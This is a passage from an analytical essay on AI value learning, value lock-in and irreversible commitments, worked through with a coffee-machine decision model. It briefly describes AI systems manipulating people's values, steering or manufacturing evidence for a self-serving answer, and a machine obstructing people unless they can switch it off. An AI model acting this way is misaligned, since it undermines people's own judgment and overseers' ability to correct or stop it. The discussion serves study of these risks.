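The persuasive chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift by chance. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out chance drift as the explanation, but the sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the result on strictness.

Chatbots without such instructions seem to have a weaker effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 people to write advice about real dilemmas. Three groups first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. These groups' priorities still moved towards personal interests, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale compared with a group that read a fixed text. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which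 involved no chatbot.

Influence isn't always harmful, either. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans for *DeliberationBench*, a study of 65 policy proposals and six language models. About 44 percent of those who discussed the proposals with a model said it had changed their views. Their average views tended to move in the same direction as those of citizens who had earlier debated the same proposals in organised groups with balanced briefings. The spread of opinion grew slightly, whereas it had shrunk in the earlier debates.

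Each of these studies measured one short encounter, and none of the chatbots was learning its own goals from the people it talked to. The studies suggest that a machine with an incentive to change someone's values could have some success, and that an ordinary conversation has little lasting effect by itself.

Effects could build up if machines and people keep learning from each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one AI adviser and N − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The adviser learns from the users with weight λ₁, and the users trust the adviser with weight λ₂. They treat its advice as independent, although it partly consists of their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group becomes confident of a wrong answer whenever

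(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights only slightly above 0.1 in each direction are enough to cross the threshold. Below it, the users' own observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. Adding users doesn't necessarily push the system over the threshold, because people may trust each opinion less in a larger crowd.

Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures of variety pointed downward after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence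 and say they don't know what caused the drops.

A feedback loop can form even if the AI learns nothing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who exchange opinions through a biased system that alters their messages. The system never changes, but the group's opinion becomes more biased as people keep responding to each other's altered messages.

The model from Qiu and colleagues assumes that a true answer exists and that people keep making observations that pull them towards it. For values that people have yet to form, there may be no such pull, and the model doesn't cover that case.

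### Institutions that could preserve a guess

The coffee machine's guess affects one woman. The most ambitious claims about lock-in, a state in which values can no longer change in practice, concern whole civilisations. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They make three claims about what would then be feasible:

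1. People could preserve detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions, run by AI, that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped them or the values themselves called for stopping.
3. Such an institution could last for millions of years at least, and perhaps trillions, if most of the leading economic and military powers backed its creation and gave it the means to defend itself.

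The first claim relies on copying. If each of three copies has a 1 percent chance of damage, and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03 percent. With five copies, the chance that most fail is about 0.001 percent. An institution could also store whole digital minds, and so preserve both the values and the ability to apply them to new situations.

The second claim is less certain, because an AI system's values might change as it learns new facts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could refer hard decisions to fresh copies of the original system, or let many systems vote so that random changes cancel out. A very cautious institution could keep its systems away from any reasoning that might change their values, even if this halted progress in philosophy.

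All these methods preserve whatever the institution started with, even if it was a guess. They copy the coffee machine's 0.7 as easily as a value people have considered for centuries.

Provisional values could become permanent without anyone deciding that the learning was finished. Forethought describes how a dominant group might first make its arrangements stable for a few decades, then use that time to extend them to a few hundred years, and so on. There might be no particular moment when the values became locked in.

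Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman stress that they are arguing about feasibility, not likelihood. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution with unchangeable goals. Encounters with alien civilisations could end an otherwise stable arrangement.

Other writers doubt that value lock-in is likely, many of them in response to the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which warned of it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and suppresses deviation. In the second, competition continues until the values that compete best become the most common. The second process could also end in stability, but it would preserve someone's starting guess only if that guess happened to compete well.

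Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects institutions, which can preserve many different values without permanent war. The objection is a reason to doubt that lock-in is inevitable, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue only that some institutions could achieve it.

Another common objection is that the effects of what we do now will wash out over long enough periods. MacAskill addresses it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, he lists mechanisms that could prevent this, such as AI-enforced institutions and the first immortal beings, but says he is not very confident they will occur. Holden Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible, but on the blog Cold Takes he describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

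Lock-in for millions of years therefore remains speculative. But values can become permanent for the people they affect in far less time. The coffee guarantee, for example, would be permanent for the woman if it lasted for the rest of her life.

### The cost of waiting

A machine could avoid permanent mistakes by never committing to anything, but this also does harm. Each year that it serves coffee on request, the woman gets 4 points less than she would from the best action if W is true, and 12 less if C is true. These losses are as irreversible as any guarantee.

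Wei Dai, the commenter who thought Carlsmith gave up too soon on idealised values, raised a similar worry with Armstrong. If a machine's picture of human values stayed fuzzy forever, it might spend enormous resources on values that people could have held but don't. Armstrong replied that the fuzziness would never completely disappear, and that he would accept a known loss to avoid maximising the wrong values precisely, which would probably be worse. He thought this more attractive if people's values have diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before.

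This depends on how strongly returns diminish. Suppose a machine splits its resources evenly between two possible sets of values, only one of which people actually hold. People get 50 percent of the value they could have had if value grows in proportion to resources, and about 71 percent if it grows with the square root of resources.

Wei Dai answered that the fuzzy machine is safe only if people can switch it off before it has used up most of the resources. Otherwise it might obstruct them as they tried to work out their values, because those values would move away from its own. People's safety would then depend mostly on their ability to stop the machine. This argument seems right, and it applies to cautious machines in general.

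### Deciding in two periods

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what the machine might learn. Suppose it serves the woman for two years, which count equally, and that with probability q a new kind of evidence arrives after the first year and reveals which account is true. Since W and C both predict everything she does and says, this evidence would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a better understanding of cravings combined with an agreement about what counts as a preference.

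| Plan | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee coffee now | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Serve on request, evidence arrives | 3.6 | 10 | 13.6 |
| Serve on request, no evidence | 3.6 | 4 | 7.6 |

If the evidence arrives, the machine guarantees the coffee under W or removes it under C, and either is worth 10. If it doesn't, the machine guarantees the coffee in the second year, for an average of 4. Waiting is therefore better when

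3.6 + 10q + 4(1 − q) > 8

which simplifies to q > 1/15. A machine that is sure q is zero expects only 7.6 from waiting, so it commits at once. The coffee machine in the first example is in this position, because its designers gave it two accounts that no evidence could ever separate.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied this kind of choice in decisions such as whether to develop wild land. They showed that people commit too readily to an irreversible option if they replace uncertain benefits with averages and ignore what they may learn later. Economists call the value this calculation leaves out *quasi-option value*. For the coffee machine it is 6q, and the machine gives up 0.4 points in the first year to keep it.

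It is generous to assume that the evidence would settle the matter completely. Suppose it would instead move the probability of W from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. At 0.9, the machine would guarantee the coffee, which is worth 8, and at 0.5, it would serve coffee on request, which is worth 2. The average is 5, only 1 more than the machine can get without evidence, so waiting is better only if q is above 0.4.

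A longer future favours waiting. If the woman has 20 years ahead of her and conclusive evidence could arrive only after the first year, q has to exceed just 1 in 285. If the evidence could arrive after any year, the machine may never stop waiting. With an indefinite future and a discount rate of 0.9, gaining 6 points in every later year is worth 6 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 54 points now, so waiting another year is worthwhile whenever the yearly chance of evidence exceeds 0.4/54, or 1 in 135. The machine faces the same choice each year, so it waits again. At a yearly chance of 1 percent, which is above that threshold, the evidence would take a century to arrive on average.

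The calculation also assumes that the machine can't influence the evidence. A machine that could benefit from one answer might wait for evidence for that answer, or bring that evidence about.

### Keeping the stop reversible

Designers could give every decision a review date. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. Suppose the coffee machine could guarantee coffee for one year, after which the guarantee would lapse unless somebody renewed it. The first year would be worth 4 and the second 4 + 6q, for a total of 8 + 6q. For every value of q, this is better than waiting and at least as good as committing permanently. If commitments can actually lapse, the machine can act on its best guess and still use what it might learn later.

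But a year of guaranteed coffee might strengthen the craving, and that damage would outlast the guarantee. Suppose removing the coffee under C would afterwards be worth 0 instead of 10. Conclusive evidence would then raise the second year's average only from 4 to 7, and the temporary guarantee would be worth 8 + 3q. Serving coffee on request in the first year would be better if q exceeded 2/15.

A review can also fail because the reviewers have changed, as Bob had when he asked for more conspiracy theories. Or it can become a formality, with each renewal seeming too small to justify a new decision. Making the commitment lapse by default helps with the second problem but not the first.

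A limit on irreversible acts would forbid the machine from permanently guaranteeing or removing the coffee. It could still serve coffee on request, which would score an average of 0.4 points a year less than the guarantee. If C is true, the woman gets −2 a year instead of −10, and someone can still help her later.

Deciding what counts as irreversible is difficult. The machine could put a coffee tap in every room, stop buying tea and introduce her to friends who meet only in cafés. Somebody could undo any one of these steps, but together they might make it very hard for her to return to a life without coffee. A rule strict enough to prevent this would forbid almost everything, since even serving a cup may strengthen a habit. The rule would also have to account for the permanent effects of doing nothing.

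Armstrong's remedy for drift is to tie a machine's values to their starting point. This would also limit how much the machine could gain by changing what people want. But if the machine started from Bob's values after his conversion, the tie would keep him a conspiracy theorist. The would-be poet's case also shows that the tie doesn't prevent the machine from influencing people.

Measuring the distance between a machine's values and ours causes a further problem. A commenter on *Values determined by "stopping" properties* observed that what a set of values recommends depends partly on the resources each option requires. If producing simple pleasure took a thousandth of the resources needed for a flourishing human life, a machine that filled the universe with pleasure would seem to have values very far from ours. If it took a millionth, a machine with values close to ours might do the same.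 Designers who measured distance by what a machine recommends could therefore penalise it for a change in the resources required.

Finally, designers could give the machine a prior that allows for evidence nobody has foreseen. This keeps q above zero, so the machine has a reason to avoid permanent acts even when it can't identify any evidence that would change its conclusions. It would also need some way to interpret unforeseen evidence, since Bayes' theorem requires a probability for the evidence under each account. And q is another number that the designers have to choose. They could base it on how often new methods have settled old questions about what people want, but that record may be a poor guide to questions on which every known method has failed.

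This protection can also wear off. Suppose the yearly chance of new evidence is unknown, and the machine starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years without new evidence, it puts the chance for the next year at 1/(n + 2). At a discount rate of 0.9, the threshold is 1 in 135, and the estimate falls below it after 134 years. A machine that served the same household for that long would then permanently guarantee the coffee, based on the same 0.7 it started with.
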